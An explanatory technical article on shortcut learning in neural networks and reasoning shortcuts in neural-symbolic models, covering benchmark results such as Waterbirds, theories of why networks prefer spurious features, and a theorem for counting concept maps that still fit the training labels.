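# Mitigating shortcut learning in neural and neural-symbolic models

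## What is a shortcut, and what does it look like in each kind of model?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model gets the right answers in training by a rule other than the one its designers intended. The model scores well on test data that resemble its training data but fails, sometimes badly, when conditions change. Ordinary neural networks, which map an input, such as a photograph, directly to an answer, are prone to it. Neural-symbolic models, which combine a network with explicit logical rules, are also prone to it, but the fault can be in a different place and harder to spot.

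The usual example is a network trained to recognise cows from photographs in which nearly all the cows stand on grass. The network could fit these photographs about equally well by looking for the animal or by looking for the grass. Looking for the animal is the *intended rule*, the relation between input and label that the designers want the model to learn. Looking for the grass is a *shortcut*, a different rule that fits the training data equally well or nearly so but fails when conditions change. The animal's shape is a *core feature*, a property of the input that the intended rule uses, while grass is a *spurious feature*, one that is only correlated with the label in the training data. More photographs of cows on grass would be *in-distribution* data, drawn from the same distribution as the training set. Photographs of cows on a beach would be *out-of-distribution*, because the background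 that accompanied cows in training has changed.

The cow on the beach comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They gave photographs of cows to a commercial tagging service, ClarifAI. It tagged an animal in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five tags described the water, the shore and the absence of people, but not the cows. The paper's stronger evidence comes from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that passing animals trigger. The researchers trained a classifier on images from ten locations. It misclassified 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from nine other locations in the same region. Background probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since cameras and lighting also differ between locations. When the researchers cropped each image to a box around the animal, which removed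 most of the scenery, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new locations was still more than double the rate at the original ones.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "shortcut learning" and its framing. Researchers had already studied parts of the problem under other names, such as dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. The paper treats these as one phenomenon and distinguishes shortcuts from other rules a model might learn. Some rules don't fit the training data. Others fit it but fail on new data from the same distribution, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both the training data and new data from the same distribution, and fails only out of distribution, where the intended rule still works.

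In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing once the positions no longer matched the shapes, because it had learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would all have worked on the training images, and nothing in those images marks shape as the right choice. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", so whether a model has taken a shortcut depends on what somebody wanted from it.

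### Why a high average can hide a shortcut

If 95% of the cows in a test set stand on grass, a model that recognizes all of those and 40% of the others scores 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 = 97% overall. The overall score alone doesn't show that the model misses most cows away from grass.

Training has the same weakness. *Standard training*, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

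(1/n) · Σᵢ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The loss measures how far the model's answer for the input xᵢ is from the correct label yᵢ. A rare kind of example adds little to the sum, so a model can do badly on it and still have a low average loss.

Splitting the data into groups fixes the measurement problem. A *group* contains the examples with the same label and the same value of a spurious feature, so cows on grass form one group and cows elsewhere form another. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's lowest accuracy on any group, which is 40% for the cows above.

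Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds for this purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. With standard training, a common image network (ResNet50) reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group, where a group is a combination of bird type and background. The test images are balanced between backgrounds, but the researchers weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. The 97.3% therefore estimates performance on data like the training data, and a plain average over the test images would be lower.

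They also found this gap in two other datasets. On celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. On sentence pairs, where words like "never" tend to accompany contradictions, the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%.

Worst-group accuracy has limits. Researchers can define the groups only after they suspect a particular spurious feature. A low score also suggests a shortcut but doesn't quite prove one, because the networks in these experiments classified nearly every training example correctly, including the rare ones, and any model would struggle to generalise from 56 examples.

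### Models that work through concepts

A *neural-symbolic predictor* first extracts named concepts from its input, then applies rules to them to reach an answer. A *concept* is an intermediate property, such as "red light" or "the digit 4". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, uses the example of a car that must decide from a dashcam image whether to stop.

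The image goes into a neural network, the *concept extractor*, which outputs a probability for each concept, such as 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The *inference layer* then turns these probabilities into a label using *prior knowledge*, the logical rules that people write in advance. The only rule here is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise it may go. Since a red light is very likely, the label is "stop".

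The weakness is in the training data, which usually pair each image with only the correct action, because marking every pedestrian and traffic light by hand is expensive. Training labels for the concepts themselves, known as *concept supervision*, are uncommon. Without them, training corrects the extractor only through the final action. An extractor could report a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, and a pedestrian whenever there is a red light, and the car would still stop every time it should, because the rule treats the two alike. More dashcam images would not help, because the action would be right on all of them.

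Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, introduced the term *reasoning shortcut* for neural-symbolic models of this kind: the labels are correct and obey the rules, but the model reaches them through concepts that mean the wrong thing. They ran into the problem while training models on one task after another. In one of their examples, a model must decide whether two objects have the same colour, first with grey and red objects and later with green and blue ones. It can succeed at both tasks by sorting the four colours into just two concepts, which ruins it for a later task that mixes them. (The phrase also has an older and different use. Jiang and Bansal applied it in 2019 to question-answering models that match keywords instead of combining several facts.)

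*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over concepts, given the input, that makes the training labels as probable as the model can make them but differs from the true distribution of the concepts. The wrong concepts are therefore not a result of poor optimisation, since the model already fits the training labels as well as it can.

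The same paper shows what can follow when someone reuses the concepts. Suppose engineers move the extractor into an ambulance, which in an emergency may pass a red light as long as no pedestrian is on the road. With the two concepts swapped, the results are these:

| On the road | Extractor reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Goes, correctly | Go | Go |
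| Red light | Pedestrian | Stops, correctly | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops, correctly | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stops, correctly | Stop | Stop |

The ambulance waits at the light it may pass and drives on when there is a person in front of it.

The overview by Marconato and colleagues points out that a reasoning shortcut leaves label accuracy intact, so it doesn't affect a user who wants only correct decisions under the original rule. It is a problem for people who want to reuse the concepts or treat them as an explanation. For example, a car may correctly stop for a pedestrian but misinform its owner by giving "red light" as the reason.

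### Three ways of using the rules

Neural-symbolic methods differ in where the rules enter, and three of them recur throughout research on reasoning shortcuts.

DeepProbLog puts the rules into a probabilistic reasoning layer. It goes through every concept vector c, meaning every complete list of which concepts are present and which are absent, and adds up the probability of those that lead to the label y:

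P(y | x) = Σ_c u(y | c) · P(c | x)

P(c | x) is the probability that the extractor gives to c for the image x. DeepProbLog treats the concepts as independent, so this is the product of the separate concept probabilities. The factor u(y | c) is 0 if the rules exclude y given c, and 1 if y is the only label they allow. If they allow several labels, the weight is divided equally among them. In the driving example, the probability of "stop" is the sum of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for a red light together with a pedestrian, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for a red light alone and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for a pedestrian alone, which is 0.92. The green light drops out because it isn't in the rule. Swapping the probabilities of "pedestrian" and "red light" gives 0.92 again, so training doesn't favor either version. The number of concept vectors grows exponentially with the number of concepts, so DeepProbLog compiles the rules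 into a more compact circuit. The benefit of this approach is that any label that contradicts the rules gets probability zero.

Semantic Loss turns the rules into a penalty during training. A network predicts both the concepts and the label, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predicted concepts are consistent with the true label. For the dashcam image above, that is −log 0.92, or about 0.08. Training minimises the usual label loss plus this penalty times a weight that the designers choose. After training, the network outputs the label directly without using the rules, so its predictions may break them.

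Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. In the default version, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, so "pedestrian or red light" is true to the degree 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.92. DeepProbLog gives the same value only because this rule is so simple. Fuzzy logic can assign different values to logically equivalent statements. For example, "red light or red light" is true to the degree 0.99, although "red light" alone is true to the degree 0.9. Training increases the degree to which the predictions satisfy the rules, towards a maximum of 1. At test time, the model picks the most probable concept vector and then the label that best fits it under the rules.

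These differences affect how training proceeds but do not remove the swapped extractor. In the paper that gives the formal definition, Marconato and colleagues prove that when each set of true concepts determines one label, any reasoning shortcut that assigns concepts with certainty and is optimal for DeepProbLog is also optimal for the other two methods.

### Wrong feature or wrong meaning

A network that recognizes cows by the grass relies on the wrong input feature. An extractor that labels pedestrians as red lights may rely on the right part of the image, the pedestrian, but it has learned the wrong meaning for the concept "red light".

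The practical difference lies in how each fault comes to light. New photographs with changed backgrounds will expose the cow classifier. They need not expose the swapped driving concepts, which give the correct action on every image for as long as the rule stays the same. It takes a new rule, like the ambulance's, or a direct check of the concepts. (Some reasoning shortcuts do depend on gaps in the training data, and for those, new combinations of concepts can be enough.)

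One model can have both kinds of shortcut. An extractor might detect pedestrians by the zebra crossings they usually walk on. Its "pedestrian" concept would then be roughly right in town but fail on a country road, the same problem as in the cow example, now inside a neural-symbolic model. Marconato and colleagues make this distinction when they discuss earlier work by Stammer and colleagues, who studied input-level shortcuts that arise in neural-symbolic models even when the concepts are high-quality.

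### Measuring the concepts

Since label accuracy cannot reveal a wrong meaning, researchers compare the predicted concepts with the true ones on test examples that have concept annotations. The usual score is *concept F1*. For a single concept such as "red light", precision is the share of the model's "red light" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual red lights that the model identifies. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and concept F1 is the average F1 over the concepts. It ranges from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 as a percentage.

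A model can predict labels almost perfectly while getting nearly every concept wrong. Marconato and colleagues trained models to add two handwritten digits, using training pairs that let a model swap even and odd digits without changing any of the sums. The model with Semantic Loss scored an F1 of 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. On BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. An extractor trained directly on the concept labels reached only 60.3, so the 39.4 should be compared with about 60 rather than 100. Some of the shortfall must come from concepts that are hard to recognise or poorly annotated.

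A second measure, from *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), targets one particular failure. *Concept collapse* is the merging of several true concepts into one predicted concept. To compute it, researchers build a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true combination of concepts and a column for each predicted one. If the table has m columns and the model ever uses p of them, then

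collapse = 1 − p/m

"Pedestrian" and "red light" can combine in four ways. An extractor that reports only a red light for every hazard, whether it is a light, a pedestrian or both, uses two of the four columns ("red light only" and "nothing"), so its collapse is 0.5. The measure is crude, because a single stray prediction is enough to count a column as used. It also misses the swapped extractor, which uses all four columns and so has a collapse of 0, the same as a perfect extractor. The swap does show up in the extractor's concept F1.

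## Why do neural networks prefer the shortcut?

Sometimes a shortcut is informative. If the animal in a photograph is blurred, the grass is extra evidence that it is a cow, and a model that uses both will have a lower average loss on similar photographs than one that uses only the animal. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the in-distribution test loss, so removing that reliance can raise that loss.

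That can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained on Waterbirds still rely on the background, even though the bird alone determines the label and the background is wrong for one training image in twenty. Since 2020 researchers have proposed several causes, including the complexity of the intended rule, the course of training, the size of the network and the loss function. A small example helps to distinguish them.

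### An example with two features

Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core feature c always equals y. The spurious feature s equals y in 95% of the training examples and −y in the other 5%, the *exceptions*. The model receives c and 3s as inputs. The factor of 3 makes the spurious input larger in scale, much as a background fills more of a picture than a bird does.

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and predicts the sign of the score. Its loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the *margin*, y times the score. The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. Starting from zero, one gradient step at learning rate r sets each weight to 0.5r times the average of y times the input. That average is 1 for c and 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7 for the spurious input, so the weights become 0.5r and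 1.35r. The second weight multiplies 3s, which gives the score

0.5r·c + 4.05r·s

An ordinary example now has a margin of 4.55r. An exception has a margin of 0.5r − 4.05r = −3.55r, so the model misclassifies every exception. Tripling the scale of s multiplies the feature's contribution to the margin by nine, because the scale affects both the gradient and the input.

Many other weights would classify all the training examples correctly. The *maximum-margin solution* has the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every example a margin of at least 1. If w₁ is the weight on c and w₂ is the weight on 3s, ordinary examples require w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and exceptions require w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which means the solution uses c alone. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin direction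 if it runs forever, so a model that relies on the shortcut at first ought to end up using the intended rule.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed almost the same problem and showed that the contribution of s relative to c falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, because gradients shrink as the examples become well fitted. The decline is slower when the correlation is stronger. In the example above, with r = 0.1, the model classifies the exceptions correctly after a couple of hundred steps. The contribution of s then settles near ½ ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 1.47, where the gradients on its weight from the ordinary examples and the exceptions cancel, while the contribution of c grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. It takes more than 50 million steps for s to contribute less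 than a tenth as much as c.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect a *statistical skew*, and they isolated it in neural networks. They made two copies of each training image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that opposed it. Then they duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they don't change the maximum-margin solution. Yet the networks trained with the duplicates relied more on the spurious feature, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

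Still, the model in the two-feature example learns to classify the exceptions correctly early in training, while real networks take longer to do so for waterbirds on land, if they do at all. The example must lack something that real networks and images have.

### Simple features come first

One difference is that c is as easy to compute as s, whereas the shape of a bird is harder to compute than the colour of the background. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise by defining a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify by it. A linear feature needs one piece. In a "slab" feature, positive and negative examples alternate in bands, and five bands need four pieces.

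"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" describes networks trained on data with one linear feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To test which features the networks used, the study shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which removed its information about the label. The networks fell to chance when the linear feature was shuffled, but shuffling all the others made no difference. In an image version, each picture combined a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4% when it could use only the vehicles.

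This *simplicity bias* can lower accuracy even in-distribution. When Shah and colleagues made the linear feature only 95% predictive and kept the seven-band features perfectly predictive, the networks still relied on the linear feature and scored about 95% on test data. Without the linear feature, they learned the seven-band features and scored 100%.

Later work supports the basic claim. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network whose label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input is useful alone. If the data also contain a linear spurious feature, it competes with the intended feature during training and eventually suppresses it, and it always dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar preference at a realistic scale.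 Networks learned to classify textures from a few low-frequency components (coarse patterns of light and dark), although the many high-frequency components were more predictive. The same work cites evidence that optimisers without gradients also favour simple solutions, perhaps because these take up far more of the space of possible weights, so gradient descent may not fully explain the preference.

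*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the images of digits and vehicles. By treating a network's leading spectral components as its most important features, it readily finds networks that do use the vehicles. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce networks that ignore the vehicles, but other solutions can be found.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the amount of data also matters. They treat learning as compression, where the best rule minimizes the total bits needed to describe the rule and the labels given the rule. With a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, each label still takes about 0.29 bits on average. If a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, it gives a shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. They found that networks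 moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor. On this account, more data helps only if it includes examples where the shortcut fails, because otherwise the complex rule doesn't shorten the description of the labels.

### Well-fitted examples lose their pull

Simplicity bias explains what a network learns first. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this bias does not explain why the network fails to pick up a more predictive feature later.

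*Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains this preference through cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss, and an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the other's. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the grass alone gives a picture of a cow a margin of 5, the picture has lost nearly all its influence on training, so the network can learn little from it about the shape of cows.

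In one demonstration, the researchers trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking classes of points in a plane. The network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the classes slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

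The general result concerns two features that overlap in the same examples. If the first is stronger, then making it stronger still reduces the network's final response to the second:

dz₂*/d(σ₁²) < 0

Here σ₁ is the strength of the first feature and z₂* is the response to the second at the end of training. The proof assumes weak overlap and a very wide network, which behaves as if it were linear in its parameters (the *neural tangent kernel* regime). Strength combines how predictive a feature is with how easily a network can extract it.

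*Gradient Starvation* also discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows has no error left from which to learn chess.

The best-known test in the same paper uses Colored MNIST, in which a digit's colour matches its label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. A network with standard training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test, compared with 73.0% for one that saw only grey digits. However, this preference for colour needs no special explanation, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, which makes colour a better predictor of the training labels than shape. The effect of penalising large output scores is more informative. The penalty raised accuracy to 68.4%, but the network had still learned the colour, since its accuracy on coloured images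 without digits was 9.4%, the same as the standard network's. It was just less certain about colour, so shape could change its answer.

The same shrinking gradients can also lead a network away from the shortcut, an effect that *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes as *shortcut saturation*. As the gradients from ordinary examples shrink, the exceptions account for a growing share of the total, which in capable models can be enough to overcome simplicity bias. In the two-feature example, the exceptions' share grows from 5% at the start to half by the time the contribution of s has settled.

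Starvation should therefore be worst when a shortcut never fails in training, as with the red arrows. Waterbirds does have exceptions to its shortcut, and large networks fit nearly all of them in training, but the way they fit them is a problem.

### Spare capacity can memorise the exceptions

Suppose the two-feature problem has 100 training examples, five of which are exceptions, and each example has its own extra input that equals 10 for that example and 0 for all the others. Real images have no such inputs, but their random details are nearly unique and can also identify individual examples.

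A weight of 1/3 on the spurious input gives every ordinary example a margin of 1 and adds (1/3)² = 0.11 to the sum of squared weights. The five exceptions then have a margin of −1. Raising each margin by 2 takes a weight of 0.2 on that example's private input, and the five weights add 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. The total is 0.31, compared with 1 for using c alone. The smallest sum comes from a mixture that gives new examples a score of about 0.21c + 0.64s. This mixture classifies all 100 training examples correctly and gets every new exception wrong. It is also the maximum-margin solution, so longer training would not help.

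Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They increased model size well past the point where the models fit the whole training set, and weighted the examples so that every group counted equally. In hair colour classification, worst-group test error was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for large networks with no training errors. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and, at best, 42.4% for models that fitted every training example. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

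They argue that training favours the solution that requires the least memorisation. If the core feature is noisy, a model that relies on it must memorise a constant fraction of the training set, whereas a model that relies on a cleaner spurious feature has to memorise only the exceptions. In their simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group only when exceptions were rare and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core one. With groups of equal size, larger models did better on the worst group too.

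This seems to conflict with a common way of finding exceptions. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) trains a deliberately small language model and treats the examples it misclassifies as exceptions, because small models rely more on shortcuts. Weighting probably explains the difference. In standard training, a small model can neglect rare examples with little effect on its average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues also found poor worst-group results at every model size when they did not reweight. Once the exceptions carry as much weight as everything else, a small model can neither neglect nor memorise them, so it has to find a rule that covers them.

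Nagarajan and colleagues show that memorising can require smaller weights even when the core features are perfectly predictive. In real images, separating many examples takes larger weights than separating a few. A model can therefore keep its weights smaller by classifying most images with the background and using the core features only for the exceptions. They call this effect a *geometric skew*. Let q be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the spurious feature is ±1, its weight in the maximum-margin solution is at least 1 − 2√q. When q is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the background lowers the margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to turn a margin of 1 negative.

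Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning mostly to the loss, which drives training towards the maximum-margin solution. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with a core feature that always predicted the label, a spurious feature that was right 90% of the time and ten times as large, and 298 noise inputs. The model classified every training example correctly but still scored below 40% after 50,000 passes through the data on a test that reversed the spurious correlation. Its accuracy was about 30% on new exceptions, the examples where the spurious feature is wrong. They prove that with few enough exceptions, enough noise inputs and a large enough spurious feature, the maximum-margin solution relies more on the spurious feature than on the core one. This happens because weights built from the exceptions' noise raise the exceptions' margins in proportion to the number of noise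 inputs, d, but disturb the other examples only in proportion to √d.

The rival accounts do not easily explain this experiment. Both features are linear, so neither is simpler in Shah and colleagues' sense. The model has fewer weights than examples, so it isn't overparameterised in the usual sense. The assumptions of the gradient starvation theorem do not hold for this data.

On real images, Puli and colleagues' evidence is less direct. Varying only the learning rate and weight decay changed worst-group accuracy on the hair-colour task by more than 20 points. The best setting reached 72.8% with standard training, far above the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019. Puli and colleagues think the better settings stop margins from growing. However, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that networks still prefer shortcut features when margins are controlled,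 so the tendency towards large margins cannot be the only major cause.

### Some features are easier to extract

The remaining factor is the input itself. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the training labels, and *availability* is how easily a model can extract it. In the two-feature example, c is more predictive, but s is more available because of its scale.

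Researchers in one study generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When the spurious feature's scale was large enough, networks relied on it too heavily even if it was less predictive, for example when it was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. In images where the colours of a circle and a square indicated the label, a standard network relied more on the circle when it covered four times as many pixels as the square, even if the circle was less reliable.

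Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for the trade-off between scale and predictivity in a wide two-layer network, using an approximation to the network's kernel. A feature's influence is proportional to a·μ, where a is its scale and μ measures its predictivity (1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time, 1.04 for 85%). In theory, the 85% feature has more influence once its scale exceeds about 1.24 times that of the 90% feature.

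They found almost no such bias in linear models, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The likely reason is that the inputs they used contained only the two features and no independent noise, so a linear model had no way to memorise exceptions. Scale can mislead a linear model at the start of training, as in the first step of the two-feature example, but scale alone does not keep it misled.

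Real images fit this account reasonably well. On Waterbirds, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and shrinking the background or removing its colour improved the recognition of birds on mismatched backgrounds. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that networks first learn the features that vary most in the raw data. In a two-class version of Colored MNIST, colour alone accounts for 25.43% of the variance. But availability early in training does not fully predict which features a network will end up using. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* measured this early availability on Waterbirds and missed a second shortcut, which the network learned later.

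### What each cause predicts about remedies

Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that "there is no one unique mechanism" behind these failures, even in the simplest tasks. That matters in practice, because the causes recommend different remedies:

| If the main cause is | This should help | This should not |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | Removing the simple feature, or adding many exceptions | Averaging several networks trained in the same way |
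| Gradient starvation | Limiting confidence on examples already fitted | More data in which the shortcut never fails |
| Statistical skew | Balancing the groups, by weighting or by selection | Training for somewhat longer |
| Memorised exceptions | Discarding ordinary examples, or using a smaller model | Reweighting a large model that fits everything |
| Preference for large margins | A loss that aims for equal margins | Training for much longer |
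| Availability | Making the spurious feature smaller or fainter | A deeper network |

The sharpest disagreement is over reweighting. In the two-feature example, giving the exceptions as much total weight as the ordinary examples removes s from the first step. But if the model also has private inputs, it still ends up at the same maximum-margin solution, because the requirement that every margin be at least 1 does not depend on how the examples are weighted. Discarding 90 of the 95 ordinary examples does remove s from the solution, because it leaves five ordinary examples and five exceptions. The hair-colour results are consistent with this. A large network trained on equal groups, using 3.4% of the data, had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model.

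Equal margins are a less certain remedy than the table suggests. They force the weight on s to zero in the original two-feature problem, but with private inputs, all 100 training examples already have a margin of exactly 1 even though the model still uses the shortcut. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal margins no longer determine a unique solution in overparameterised models, though their equal-margin losses still improved worst-group accuracy there. General penalties on the weights are even less selective. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows that penalising squared weights shrinks useful features along with spurious ones, and that penalising absolute weights can keep the shortcut and drop the useful feature when the two are closely correlated.

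All of these remedies influence which input features the model uses. If the rules allow either meaning, an extractor can swap "pedestrian" and "red light", and these remedies may not correct the swap.

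## Why do correct rules not guarantee correct concepts?

Even when the rules are accurate, training on labels alone does not correct wrong concepts that still produce the right labels. The shortcuts this allows can be counted.

Suppose the rule is that a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and the training images cover all four situations: an empty road, a red light, a pedestrian, and both. The extractor has to report the empty road as empty, because any other report would stop the car. In each of the other three situations, it can report a red light, a pedestrian or both, since all three reports lead to "stop". So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings from situations to reports satisfy the rule, but only one is correct. The other 26 include one that swaps pedestrians and red lights and one that reports a red light for every hazard.

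### The counting theorem

In their 2023 paper on reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues turned this kind of count into a general theorem. Let g stand for the true concepts in an input. A *map* α assigns a predicted concept vector α(g) to every g, and the rules β turn a concept vector into a label. The number of maps that get every training label right is

Σ_{α ∈ A} 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in S }

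A is the set of maps that the extractor can learn, and S is the set of true concept vectors in the training data. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. The correct map, α(g) = g, always passes, so the total is at least 1. Every other map that passes is a reasoning shortcut.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that each input determines its true concepts, so no image can be equally readable as a 4 and as a 9. The second is that each concept vector determines a single label, as two digits determine their sum. Under the first assumption, an extractor that gives the same answer for all images with the same true concepts is equivalent to a table that maps true concepts to predicted ones. The theorem's count is therefore a count of these tables and does not depend on the network's weights.

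The count includes only extractors that give every concept a probability of 0 or 1, but others can fit the labels too. When a pedestrian is present, an extractor might give "pedestrian" a probability of 1 and "red light" a probability of 0.5, and the car would still stop every time. Marconato and colleagues prove that any mixture of maps that fit the labels also fits them, so a single shortcut implies infinitely many.

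Some models cannot represent every mixture. For example, an extractor could respect the rule by giving half the probability to "pedestrian alone" and half to "red light alone". But DeepProbLog treats the concepts as independent, so giving each a probability of 0.5 would also give an empty road a probability of 0.25, which training would penalise. The converse also holds for DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss. Under the two assumptions, every solution that fits is a mixture of maps in the count, so if the count is 1, these methods have no reasoning shortcuts of any kind.

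### Four causes in one formula

Marconato and colleagues use the formula to identify four causes of reasoning shortcuts: the rules (β), the concept combinations in the training data (S), the training objective (the condition in braces) and the architecture of the extractor (A). A remedy can reduce the count by changing any of these.

The rules allow shortcuts whenever several concept vectors lead to the same label. Suppose the data contain every concept vector and the extractor can learn any map. If M concept vectors share a label, they multiply the number of maps that produce correct labels by M^M, because each of the M vectors can be mapped to any of the M. In the driving example, "stop" has M = 3, which gives the factor of 27. Real tasks usually have far more concept vectors than labels. In BDD-OIA, there are over two million combinations of the yes-or-no concepts but only 16 of the yes-or-no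 actions.

The effect of the data is easiest to see in digit addition, with an example from the overview by Marconato and colleagues. A single digit reader with outputs 0 to 9 looks at each image separately, and the training data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The readings of 4 and 5 must add up to 9, which leaves ten options, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. The readings of 3 and 2 must add up to 5, which leaves six. The two choices are independent, so 10 × 6 = 60 maps fit, and one of them is the intended map. Another reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. (The other six digits never appear in training, so the reader can do anything with them. The count leaves them out.)

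More images of the same two sums would not reduce the 60 possible maps, but new sums would. If the data also contain 5 + 5 = 10, the reader has to read 5 as 5 and therefore 4 as 4, which leaves only the six options for 3 and 2. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes the readings of 3 and 2, leaving only the intended map. The original sums had no digit in common, so the reader could change its readings in one without affecting the other, but 5 + 3 uses a digit from each.

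For some rules, no amount of training data guarantees correct concepts. The XOR of two bits is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Each label belongs to two of the four combinations, so even when the training data include all four, 2² × 2² = 16 maps from true bits to predicted bits give the correct labels. If one shared classifier predicts each bit separately, two maps remain, the intended one and one that swaps 0 and 1.

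The training objective contributes to the problem because it rewards only correct labels. If it also required different situations to have different concepts, 6 of the 27 driving maps would remain, but the swap would still be one of them.

Architecture often has the largest effect on the count. An extractor that processes both digit images together can classify the pair (4, 5) independently of how it classifies a 5 in any other pair. The extra sums 5 + 5 and 5 + 3 then don't constrain its output for 4 + 5, which can still be any of the ten digit pairs that sum to 9. The table applies the formula to four tasks whose training data include every combination of concepts.

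| Task | Maps that fit if the extractor can learn any map | Maps that fit with one shared reader |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 16 | 2 |
| XOR of three bits | 65,536 | 1 |
| AND of three bits | 823,543 | 1 |
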